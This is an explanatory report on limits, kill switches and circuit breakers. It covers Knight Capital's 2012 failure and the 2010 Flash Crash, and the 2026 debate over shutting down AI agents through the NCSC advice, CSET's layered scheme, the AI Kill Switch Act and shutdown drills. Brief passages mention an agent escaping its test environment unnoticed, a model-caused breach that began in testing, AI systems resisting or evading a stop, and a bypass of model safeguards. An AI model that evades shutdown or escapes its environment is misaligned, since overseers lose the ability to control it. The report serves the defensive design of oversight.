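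The audit also found that two releases, ContestTrade and FinRobot, ran model-written code on the operator's computer without isolating it. If an operator added a position limit to the same program, that code might be able to change the limit. The limit would be safer on a separate machine or with the broker.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* then estimated the harm the missing limits could cause. The researchers recorded how three models responded to various prices and news, and built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents traded a single stock according to those responses. Each agent held 300 shares. The limits prevented it from holding more and stopped it from trading once it had lost three percent of the value of a full position. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 agents that followed the responses of DeepSeek's model.

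| | Fake headline about the company | Large sale by another trader | Severe crash caused by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without limits | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The limits prevented the agents from deepening the severe crash, because agents that had lost three percent could no longer sell during it. The limits worked less well after the fake headline, when the agents sold before they had lost anything and the price still fell by at least five percent in six percent of the runs. A loss limit takes effect only after a loss, so it would also have served Knight poorly.

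The result depended heavily on what agents did when they reached the limit. In another version, agents that had lost three percent sold their shares, as an ordinary stop-loss does, instead of just stopping. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed the price down, which took other agents past their limits and caused more sales. Each stop-loss was reasonable on its own, but the agents had the same rule and held the same stock.

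These results come from a simplified market, and the crash after the headline depended on many agents deciding at similar times. When each agent had its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13 percent of runs instead of all of them, although 600 agents still caused one in 97 percent. The mechanism that favors stopping over selling is plausible even without much simulation, but the number of agents a real market could absorb is far less certain.

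The simulation also showed that setting a limit too tight can reduce trading in calm markets. The cap of 300 shares equaled each agent's starting holding, so no agent could buy more. In a calm hour, the cap and an automatic halt together cut trading by agents based on Google's model from 9.8 to 4.1 percent of their holdings. When the researchers raised the cap to 600 shares, trading returned to 9.8 percent, and the deepest price falls under the limits changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

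## Kill switches

A limit rejects only the orders that would break it, while a kill switch stops the whole system from acting. In 2012, Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that executives at trading firms typically had a simple command that halted trading at once. Howard Tai, a specialist at Aite Group, described an "automatic kill switch" as the last resort when other warnings had failed. The public record does not show whether Knight had a switch that covered SMARS, but if it did, nobody used it in time.

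### One strategy, one firm or one exchange

The Chicago Fed's list of controls that might have contained Knight's loss includes a kill switch that could stop trading "at one or more levels." The level determines how much trading stops and how much staff need to know before they can use the switch.

The lowest-level kill switch stops one trading strategy and leaves the firm's others running. It disrupts little trading, so staff can use it on a slight suspicion, but it only helps if the strategy they stop is causing the problem. Knight's staff reportedly shut off the researchers' new strategies without effect, because the fault was further along, in the router. A switch on the router would have stopped the surplus orders regardless of their cause.

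A firm-wide switch cuts every connection between the firm and the exchanges. Staff can use it without first diagnosing the fault, but the firm then can't serve any of its customers.

An exchange-level kill switch rejects a member's new orders and cancels its open ones. It works even if the member's software is out of control or its staff don't respond, but it only covers that exchange. Knight's router, SMARS, was built to look for shares on several exchanges, so if only the NYSE had cut Knight off, SMARS might have sent some of the surplus orders elsewhere.

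Clearing brokers also have a reason to hold a kill switch, because they pay if their customers can't. The Chicago Fed found that some clearing brokers could set limits for a customer on the exchange's own servers. In 2012, some exchanges required such limits, some made them optional and some did not offer them.

### What happens after someone presses it

Staff need to know in advance who may press the switch. If only the head of trading can order a stop, and it takes four minutes to reach him, the delay would cost about $41 million at Knight's average rate of loss. The Chicago Fed recommended a risk manager at each level, from trading firm to exchange, who could respond quickly when exposure passed a limit.

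A kill switch also has to deal with open orders, which remain on the exchange until someone trades against them or the firm cancels them. Suppose a router has 2,000 open orders to buy 100 shares each at $20. If the switch only blocks new orders, other traders can still sell the firm $4 million of shares.

Switching off the server may not help, because the exchange still holds the orders and the firm has cut the connection it needs to cancel them. Many exchanges therefore offer a setting that cancels a member's orders when its connection drops. Without it, the firm should block new orders, cancel the open ones, and disconnect only when the exchange has confirmed the cancellations. Some orders may trade before the cancellation arrives, so the firm has to count each one as a possible trade until the exchange confirms otherwise.

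Positions remain after a kill switch has cancelled all the orders. If Knight had stopped completely at 9:35, it would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming it had built them at its average pace. Each further one percent move against it would have cost $7.4 million. A stop can also create a new risk. Suppose a market maker buys $10 million of one bank's shares and is about to sell $10 million of another's to offset them. If the switch takes effect between the two trades, the firm is fully exposed to a fall in bank shares.

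A firm therefore needs a way to trade after a stop. The switch can have a second setting that accepts only orders that reduce a position. This depends on an accurate record of positions, and Knight's monitor was lagging that morning. The firm can also sell its position to another firm. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares Knight had accumulated, at a discount.

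If the person who wants to resume trading can also clear the stop, the firm may restart with the fault still in place. Knight's staff misjudged one repair on the morning of the collapse, so a second person should check the evidence that the fault is gone before trading resumes.

### What regulators and exchanges did after Knight

Two days after the accident, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro called it "unacceptable" and announced a meeting of experts. The SEC held this technology roundtable on 2 October 2012, and kill switches were one of the main proposals. A working group of exchanges, brokers and investors suggested that each exchange block a firm's orders once the firm's net exposure there passed a preset level.

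The SEC did not turn this into a rule. In September 2013, three weeks after a software failure stopped trading in Nasdaq-listed shares for about three hours, Schapiro's successor, Mary Jo White, met the heads of the exchanges and asked them to work on kill switches and other safeguards. The exchanges then offered kill switches as a service.

Under NYSE Rule 7.19, for example, a member or the clearing firm that guarantees its trades can set a maximum dollar amount for a day's orders, counting purchases and sales together. The firm that sets the limit chooses whether the exchange sends a notification, blocks new orders, or blocks new orders and cancels open ones when the total reaches that amount. Either firm can also order a block or a cancellation manually at any time. Nasdaq has an optional kill switch too, and the member sets its level.

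The combined total would catch a case like Knight's, but it also includes the firm's ordinary business, so the limit has to be higher than a busy day's trading. The table shows how long a limit would take to stop an error at Knight's pace of $148 million a minute. It assumes the fault starts at the open, all the trades go through one exchange, and each limit is one and a half times normal daily trading.

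| What the limit covers | Normal trading in a day | Limit | Time until the stop | Loss by then, at the constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole firm | $10 billion | $15 billion | 86 minutes | $880 million |
| One router | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 10 minutes | $101 million |
| One new programme | $100 million | $150 million | 1 minute | $10 million |

The firm-wide limit would not have triggered during Knight's 45-minute failure. A large firm therefore needs separate limits for its parts, particularly for software on its first day of use, when the firm can keep normal trading small.

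The European Union requires kill switches. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, information that Knight's staff lacked when they looked at the 33 Account. Compliance staff must at all times either have direct access to the switch or be able to reach the people who do.

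The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed a similar requirement in 2015. Its Regulation Automated Trading would have required firms to be able to disengage their algorithms immediately, cancel their open orders and block new ones. The main dispute was over a different provision, which would have given the government access to firms' source code without a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020. That December, it adopted broader principles that require futures exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading but let the exchanges choose how.

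| Who | Requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU firms that trade by algorithm | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once | Mandatory since January 2018 |
| US brokers | Block orders that exceed preset limits, under the market access rule | Limits mandatory, separate kill switch voluntary |
| Members of the NYSE and Nasdaq | Set a level at which the exchange cuts them off | Optional |
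| US firms trading futures by algorithm | Be able to disengage algorithms and cancel orders | Proposed in 2015, withdrawn in 2020 |

The EU and US rules differ less than they appear to in the table, because a US broker's mandatory limits also stop new orders automatically. But those limits do not have to cancel open orders, and they do not help when staff see a problem before any limit is reached. Neither system would have prevented Knight's long hesitation, because even the EU rule requires only that firms have a switch, and leaves their staff to decide whether to press it.

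### Automatic and manual triggers

An automatic trigger can stop a faulty system minutes sooner than a person could, but it may also stop a healthy one. Suppose a fault like Knight's occurs once every ten years, and a person would take five minutes to stop it. At the constant rate of loss, that delay costs $51 million per fault, or an average of $5.1 million a year. If a false stop costs $5 million, the trigger must cause fewer than about one a year to be worth having.

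The cost of false stops favours narrow automatic switches. Falsely stopping one strategy might cost $50,000, so the firm could tolerate about 100 such mistakes a year for the same protection as a firm-wide switch, provided the narrow switch covers the faulty part. Automating a firm-wide stop is harder to justify because each mistake costs much more. A sensible arrangement is to let software stop single strategies and routers, and to give a person the firm-wide switch.

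Manual triggers can also fail because nobody uses them, even when the hazard is obvious. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Anyone present could have pressed the button without permission or special knowledge. Perez also notes that an unnecessary sudden stop can injure riders.

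A compromise is to stop the system by default unless a person intervenes. According to a Gulf News commentary, OpenAI applies such a rule to its most severe monitoring alerts, so staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This means staff need proof to keep the system running, whereas Knight's staff kept looking for proof before stopping theirs. The right delay depends on the system, and 30 minutes would have been far too long at Knight. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to notify staff after a monitor flags something, so an agent could run for an hour after the first flag without anyone breaking the rules.

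### Why stopping an AI model may not stop its work

An AI agent's model only requests actions, and other systems carry them out. Stopping the model prevents new decisions but does not affect work those systems have already accepted.

Gulf News gives the example of an agent that handles payments. Stopping the agent may not cancel instructions it has already sent to a payment system. If the agent schedules a payment at 2:00 for 2:10 and staff stop the agent at 2:05, the payment still goes out unless someone cancels it in the payment system. Staff have to check there whether each instruction is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Open orders on an exchange pose the same problem. Stopping an agent also doesn't correct customer records it has already changed.

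Copies also make a model harder to stop. A business can run many copies of an agent at once, and a company that hosts a model cannot switch off copies that others run on their own computers. Anyone who announces that a model has stopped must therefore say whose copies they mean.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, to be replaced later by formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Gulf News reports that this may mean stopping the agents' own processes, restricting network access and cutting the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. For riskier uses, the NCSC also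 recommends naming the people responsible for an agent's activity and monitoring it in real time, according to DIGIT.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 12 November 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out a general scheme. Staff can intervene at many levels, from the hardware to the software that lets an AI system act. At each level someone has technical control over the switch, and that person does not have to work for the company that developed the model. The table applies the idea to an agent in an ordinary business.

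| What staff switch off | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The business that runs it | Instructions already sent, scheduled tasks, other copies |
| The agent's accounts and permissions | The business or its cloud provider | Work that other systems have already accepted |
| Access to the model | The company that hosts the model | Ordinary programs that the agent started, copies of the model hosted elsewhere |
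| Network connections | The business or its network provider | Activity inside the disconnected part |
| Chips or a whole data centre | The data centre's operator | Copies in other data centres |

Each level also has narrow and broad versions. Staff can block one internet address or disconnect a large part of a network, and they can shut down one chip or an entire data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader stop may cause more collateral damage by halting the work of people unconnected to the incident. They advise looking for the least disruptive step that will stop the incident. That requires knowing where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach them, and how to check that the stop worked.

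The warning matters most when the location is unknown. If someone misuses a commercial model through a known account, the host can close that account. Feldgoise and colleagues think a combination of broader stops may be necessary for an agent that has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, when it did not know who was running the agents.

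Expiring account permissions work even when the business doesn't know where every copy of an agent is running. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, who recommends them so that agents don't run forever. If a permission lasts 15 minutes and the business stops renewing it, every copy that depends on it loses access within 15 minutes. Payments already under way still need separate attention.

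A stop can also affect far more people than intended when it can't be limited to the right ones. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reports that the government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages, and by 1 July Fable 5 was back worldwide with a new filter that blocked the bypass. Customers who had no part in the problem could not use the models for almost three weeks.

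### Proposals in the United States in 2026

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing a system or moving its work to a backup.

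The department could also order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a system pursuing goals its developer or operator did not intend. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force during the review. The penalty for defying an order could be up to $20 million a day, which is about 15 days of revenue from the system for the smallest company the bill covers.

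This procedure suits an emergency that unfolds over days. At Knight's average rate of loss, the damage would have passed $100 million in just under ten minutes, and officials would still have had to establish the facts and consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. For faster errors, the useful part of the bill is its requirement that the company keep a working switch, which it could use without waiting for an order.

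The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Two days before the sponsors introduced it, the public learned that OpenAI's models had caused the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would cover the incident that helped to prompt it. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

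Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Louisiana Republican planned to introduce the bill on 16 September, but found no timetable for a vote. IT Brew, apparently referring to the same bill, describes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems. On 18 November, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw support for mandatory kill switches in both parties, but expected divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

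California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The order does not require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The governor's office announced the experts in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). One of the ideas was a kill switch for the most advanced models, which an independent organisation would continually verify, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut down their models fully.

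The EU's AI Act requires, in general terms, that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Supporters and sceptics

PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the bill's backers include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Lieu calls the idea common sense. The case for it rests on the modest claim that a company selling a powerful system should be able to turn it off, and should have checked that it can before an emergency. The June order to Anthropic supports this claim, because a company with finer controls could have obeyed without cutting off all its customers.

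Some opponents argue that a kill switch would be dangerous. A CyberScoop commentary on the proposals before Congress argues that a mandatory switch would weaken banks, power grids and water systems, because they will come to depend on AI agents. It adds that foreign governments may avoid American agents that a company could turn off remotely. The Indian Express (2026) reports a related worry that hackers could take control of the switch.

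Others doubt that a switch would stop a dangerous system. Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, told Fox News that AI systems can run on computers outside US jurisdiction, and that emergency shutdowns at different layers would help "maybe to some extent, but not completely" (NDTV, *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, and that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

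Cutting the electricity is not a sure way to stop a system either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power at short notice. They would first have to find the data centre, which might then run on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. If a company refused to stop its system, officials would probably have to go to court. The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

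The two sets of objections apply to different cases. A switch for a commercial model works well because the company controls the servers, but that control also means a false stop or a hacker could disrupt everyone who uses the model. The company's switch does not affect a copy running on unknown computers. The bill would therefore help most with errors in systems that companies run themselves, as Knight ran SMARS, and much less with the runaway systems that dominate the public debate. It also makes protecting the switch part of the design. For example, a company can require two people to approve a full shutdown while allowing one to suspend a single account.

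Perez argues that the image of a switch hides the harder problem of organising a stop, and compares four cases. An escalator stops at the press of a button. A chemical plant must shut down in the right order, because stopping one part too soon can cause an accident elsewhere. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. With AI agents, control is divided among several companies, a stop in one place may leave the activity running in another, and the system itself may resist. A single switch can therefore fail because nobody uses it, someone uses it wrongly, it reaches only part of the activity, or the system resists.

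In one study of how often people stop harmful AI, two language models from different laboratories independently classified about 1,400 reported incidents under a procedure fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the AI in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where a stop had been possible, incidents involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving informational, economic or social harm mostly lacked someone with the legal or institutional power to act. Published accounts may leave out stops that a company made quietly, so the true share of incidents without a stop could be lower.

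If the classification is roughly right, the AI Kill Switch Act addresses both gaps, but for few systems. Perez also surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

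### Testing the switch

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that organisations run a stand-down drill before giving agents access to their systems. Staff order an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped all activity and can't reach any system. They have to repeat the drill with agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what several do together.

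For the payment agent, staff could run the drill on a test copy with dummy accounts. They would let the agent work until one payment was pending, another task was due in an hour and a second agent had taken over part of the job. Someone on normal duty, who had not been told when the drill would happen, would then give the order to stop. Staff would check the records of the payment system, the e-mail server and the database for actions taken after the order, since the agent's own screen may show only that its process has ended. They would also wait out the hour to see whether the scheduled task still ran.

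The result measures the last parts of the response time, which the operator can use to set the agent's limits. If staff need 16 minutes to give the stop order and the final payment goes out four minutes later, the agent can make payments for 20 minutes, so a business that can bear a loss of $20,000 has to cap them at $1,000 a minute.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to verify a company's compliance after ordering a stop, but it does not explicitly require regular drills beforehand. California's idea of ongoing verification would be more useful because it could find a broken switch before anyone needed it. In financial markets, the EU regulation requires firms to assess their algorithmic trading systems every year, and they could test their kill switches at the same time.

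A successful drill shows that the permissions and connections work and that staff do their part when the agent does not resist, but it cannot show how a more capable agent would behave. It also applies only to the setup that staff tested, so they need to repeat it whenever they give the agent a new tool or account. An agent that could only draft invoices during the drill may since have gained permission to pay them.

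## Automatic pauses

A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading when a measured quantity, such as a price move, crosses a threshold. The pause applies to everyone trading the same thing, including firms whose systems are working properly, and normally ends after a set time. It can begin before anyone has found the faulty system. A kill switch stops only one system, which stays off until someone decides to restart it.

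A pause stops the harm while people keep responding. Suppose a faulty system loses $1 million a minute and staff need ten minutes to stop it. If a five-minute pause falls within those ten minutes, the loss is $5 million instead of $10 million. If staff do nothing during the pause, the fault continues when trading resumes.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-documented pause took place in Chicago during the Flash Crash. The staffs of two US regulators reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reprints its executive summary.

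The pause affected the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next.

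High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and then sold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same company had needed more than five hours to get through the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale.

| Time (New York) | The E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fell about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fell another 1.7 percent |
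| 2:45:28 | Reached its low of 1056, and trading paused |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed at 1056.75 |
| About three minutes later | Reached 1097 |

By the time of the pause, the buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk to less than one percent of their level that morning. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, described the last second of the fall to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Several traders' sales took the price from just under 1070 to 1062, which triggered a stop-loss order for only 150 contracts. That order pushed the price down to 1060.25 and triggered more stop-loss orders, which took it to 1059. Another order for 150 contracts took it to 1056, where more stop-loss orders were waiting.

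CME's Stop Logic software checks for this kind of chain and pauses trading if stop orders would move the price further than a set distance, which for the E-mini was six points, or about half a percent. During the pause the exchange matched no orders, but traders could enter new ones at a stated price and change or cancel existing ones.

The pause did not stop the program that had started the trouble. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and continued until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its total after the pause, when buyers had come back and the price was rising.

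Duffy was defending his company's market, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause. But the regulators, who had no stake in the software, also credited the pause with giving traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. Computers probably did most of this in the five seconds, because drivers in the take-over experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average just to respond to a signal they expected. The recovery was incomplete. According to the futures industry association FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

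### Why single stocks kept falling

The rest of the stock market had no pause across all exchanges. Market-wide circuit breakers existed, but the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 percent at a time of day when only a 20 percent fall would have triggered them.

The NYSE slowed trading in individual stocks after sharp moves, but other exchanges did not have to do the same. Duffy gave the example of Accenture, a large consulting firm. The NYSE slowed trading in its shares at 2:46:10, and orders went instead to other exchanges, which had fewer buyers. At 2:47:54 a share sold for one cent. The futures had been recovering for more than two minutes by then.

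Many trading firms' own systems also paused when prices moved too far. Like the stops over late price data described earlier, these pauses left fewer buyers. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether their firms could take on more risk, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. In some stocks the only remaining bids were "stub quotes", token prices such as one cent that market makers posted to meet their duty to quote.

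When a single firm pauses, sellers can keep trading without it. Stop Logic paused both buyers and sellers on the only exchange where the contract traded. Shares trade on many exchanges, so a pause in share trading had to cover all of them at once.

### The circuit breakers on 1 August 2012

The SEC approved such a pause on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash. If a stock's price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on all US exchanges. The scheme began with the stocks in the S&P 500, and by August 2012 it covered nearly all listed shares, though most smaller stocks had a wider threshold of 30 percent.

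Knight's router traded in 154 stocks that morning, and trading paused in few of them. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak (2012) named five in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*: China Cord Blood, CoreLogic, Kronos Worldwide, Molycorp and Trinity Industries. Financial Advisor reported "at least six" but gave price moves for the same five, from a fall of almost 18 percent in Molycorp to a rise of more than 150 percent in China Cord Blood.

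Most of the other prices probably moved too little to trigger a breaker. But the SEC found that 37 stocks in which Knight did more than half of the trading moved by more than 10 percent, so roughly 30 stocks moved that much without a pause. Wizzard Software, which more than quadrupled, is not on either report's list.

The breakers' design can explain this. They compared prices only over five minutes, so a stock could move a long way slowly without triggering a pause. A stock that rises by one percent a minute gains about 5 percent in any five minutes, half the move required to trigger a breaker, and is 56 percent higher after 45 minutes. Smaller stocks had the wider threshold.

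The breakers also did not cover the start of the trading day. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* reported in 2010 that they would take effect 15 minutes after the open. If the same hours applied in 2012, the breakers could not have paused any stock before 9:45. By then, Knight had already lost between $51 million and $153 million under the three assumptions used earlier.

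The pauses that did happen hardly slowed Knight. If five stocks each paused once for five minutes, the pauses took up 25 of the combined 6,930 minutes of trading in 154 stocks, or less than half a percent. The router could keep trading the other stocks, and the paused ones once they reopened.

Knight lost about seven cents on each dollar of its unwanted positions, so its loss did not depend on dramatic prices either. A firm that overpays by 7 percent for everything it buys can lose nearly as much on positions of that size without triggering a 10 percent circuit breaker.

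SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said that the circuit breakers had helped to limit the event's impact, according to a summary of her statement by the law firm CMS (2012). This is plausible for investors other than Knight. Someone who wanted to buy China Cord Blood that morning was better off waiting five minutes than paying two and a half times the usual price. The breakers protected people from bad prices, as the SEC had intended after the Flash Crash.

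Knight's error was sending too many orders, and price was a poor measure of that, especially in heavily traded stocks such as General Electric, which was also affected. Stop Logic worked in 2010 because it detected the problem itself, a chain of stop orders driving the price down. On 1 August 2012, a circuit breaker would have needed to measure the number of surplus shares or one firm's share of the trading.

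### Limit up-limit down

The SEC approved limit up-limit down, the replacement for the single-stock breakers, two months before the Knight accident. The new system took effect in stages from April 2013. The old breakers reacted only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could halt a stock. The new system prevents trades at extreme prices.

The US Limit Up-Limit Down mechanism sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside the band, which moves with the average. If trading cannot take place inside the band for more than 15 seconds, the stock pauses for five minutes on all exchanges.

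Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* gives the original band as 5 percent either side of the average price for stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and for certain exchange-traded products, and 10 percent for other stocks. The band doubled around the open and close, and stocks priced at $3 or less had wider bands. For a large company whose average price is $50, the normal band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. If its best offer falls to $47.50 and nobody will buy at that price, the 15 seconds begin. A buyer who takes the waiting offers in that time prevents the pause.

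The 15-second wait distinguishes a brief gap in orders from a real change in the share's value. If a company announces disastrous results at midday, its shares may be worth 20 percent less, and the pause lets the market reach the lower price through an orderly reopening.

An error can still move a price too slowly to trigger a pause. In the earlier example of a stock rising one percent a minute, the price stays about 2.5 percent above its five-minute average, well inside a 5 percent band.

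The US also kept the market-wide breakers and lowered their thresholds after the Flash Crash. The SEC made the new version permanent in March 2022, in an order titled *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

| Pause | What it measures | Threshold | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Logic, E-mini, 2010 | How far stop orders would move the price | 6 points | 5 seconds |
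| Single-stock breaker, 2010 | Price change within five minutes | 10% at launch | 5 minutes |
| Limit up-limit down, as approved in 2012 | Price against its five-minute average | 5% or 10%, wider at the open and close | 5 minutes |
| Market-wide breaker | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes for the first two, the rest of the day for the third |

All four measure prices rather than any single firm's activity. The market-wide breaker was the furthest from helping on the day of the Knight accident, when the S&P 500 closed only 0.3 percent lower.

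### 24 August 2015

Limit up-limit down had its hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese markets. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds, an average of 2.7 each.

Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like company shares. Professional traders keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund is cheaper than the shares it holds, they buy the fund and sell the shares. That morning, some of the shares had not started trading or were paused, so traders could not be sure what the baskets were worth. When a fund was paused, they could not trade it. Some funds fell much further than the assets they held.

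The repeated pauses also show a weakness of ending a pause after a fixed time. A stock can reopen after five minutes with as few buyers as before, hit its band again and pause again. The exchanges later adopted a reopening procedure that lets them extend a pause five minutes at a time when the opening auction doesn't produce an acceptable price.

In *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*, WatersTechnology columnist Bourgaize Murray doubted that halts reliably bring stability, and noted that people had made the same argument after Knight. He compared circuit breakers to the Chinese government's intervention in its market, which kept investors from selling as fast as they wanted and, some said, worsened that Monday's fall.

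### Do pauses calm markets?

According to an impact assessment for the UK government, circuit breakers are meant to calm the market and so build investors' trust. The main objection is the "magnet effect". Traders who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it begins, pushing the price to the threshold sooner. If a stock has fallen 8 percent and trading will stop at 10, someone who must sell today has a reason to sell now.

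Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made this argument in a 1994 model, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. The evidence from real markets is mixed. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), David Cho and colleagues studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where prices could not move more than a fixed percentage in a day. They found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence for the same effect near the lower limit was weak. Panic selling would have produced the opposite pattern, so it does not explain the result well.

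China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory better. A new breaker paused the market for 15 minutes after a main share index fell 5 percent and closed it for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days. On the second, trading ended within half an hour of the open, and the authorities then suspended the breaker. The two thresholds were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had strong reason to sell at once. However, Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the breaker was probably not the only cause of the selling.

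*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, is the study closest to the Knight case. It uses Nasdaq's order records to examine the US single-stock pauses introduced after the Flash Crash. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market settle on a new price. However, prices became more volatile afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Traders also changed their behaviour when they expected a pause.

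A pause can help a firm recover from an error even if the market is no calmer when trading resumes, because it gives the firm time to disconnect its faulty system. But the firm still has to trade out of its unwanted positions, so it pays the higher trading costs after the pause.

### A market-wide guardrail for AI traders

In the speech described earlier, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She is concerned that many AI agents may respond to the same event in the same way and worsen a market fall. She presented the guardrail as a question for research and did not specify what it would measure, what threshold would trigger it or how long a stop would last.

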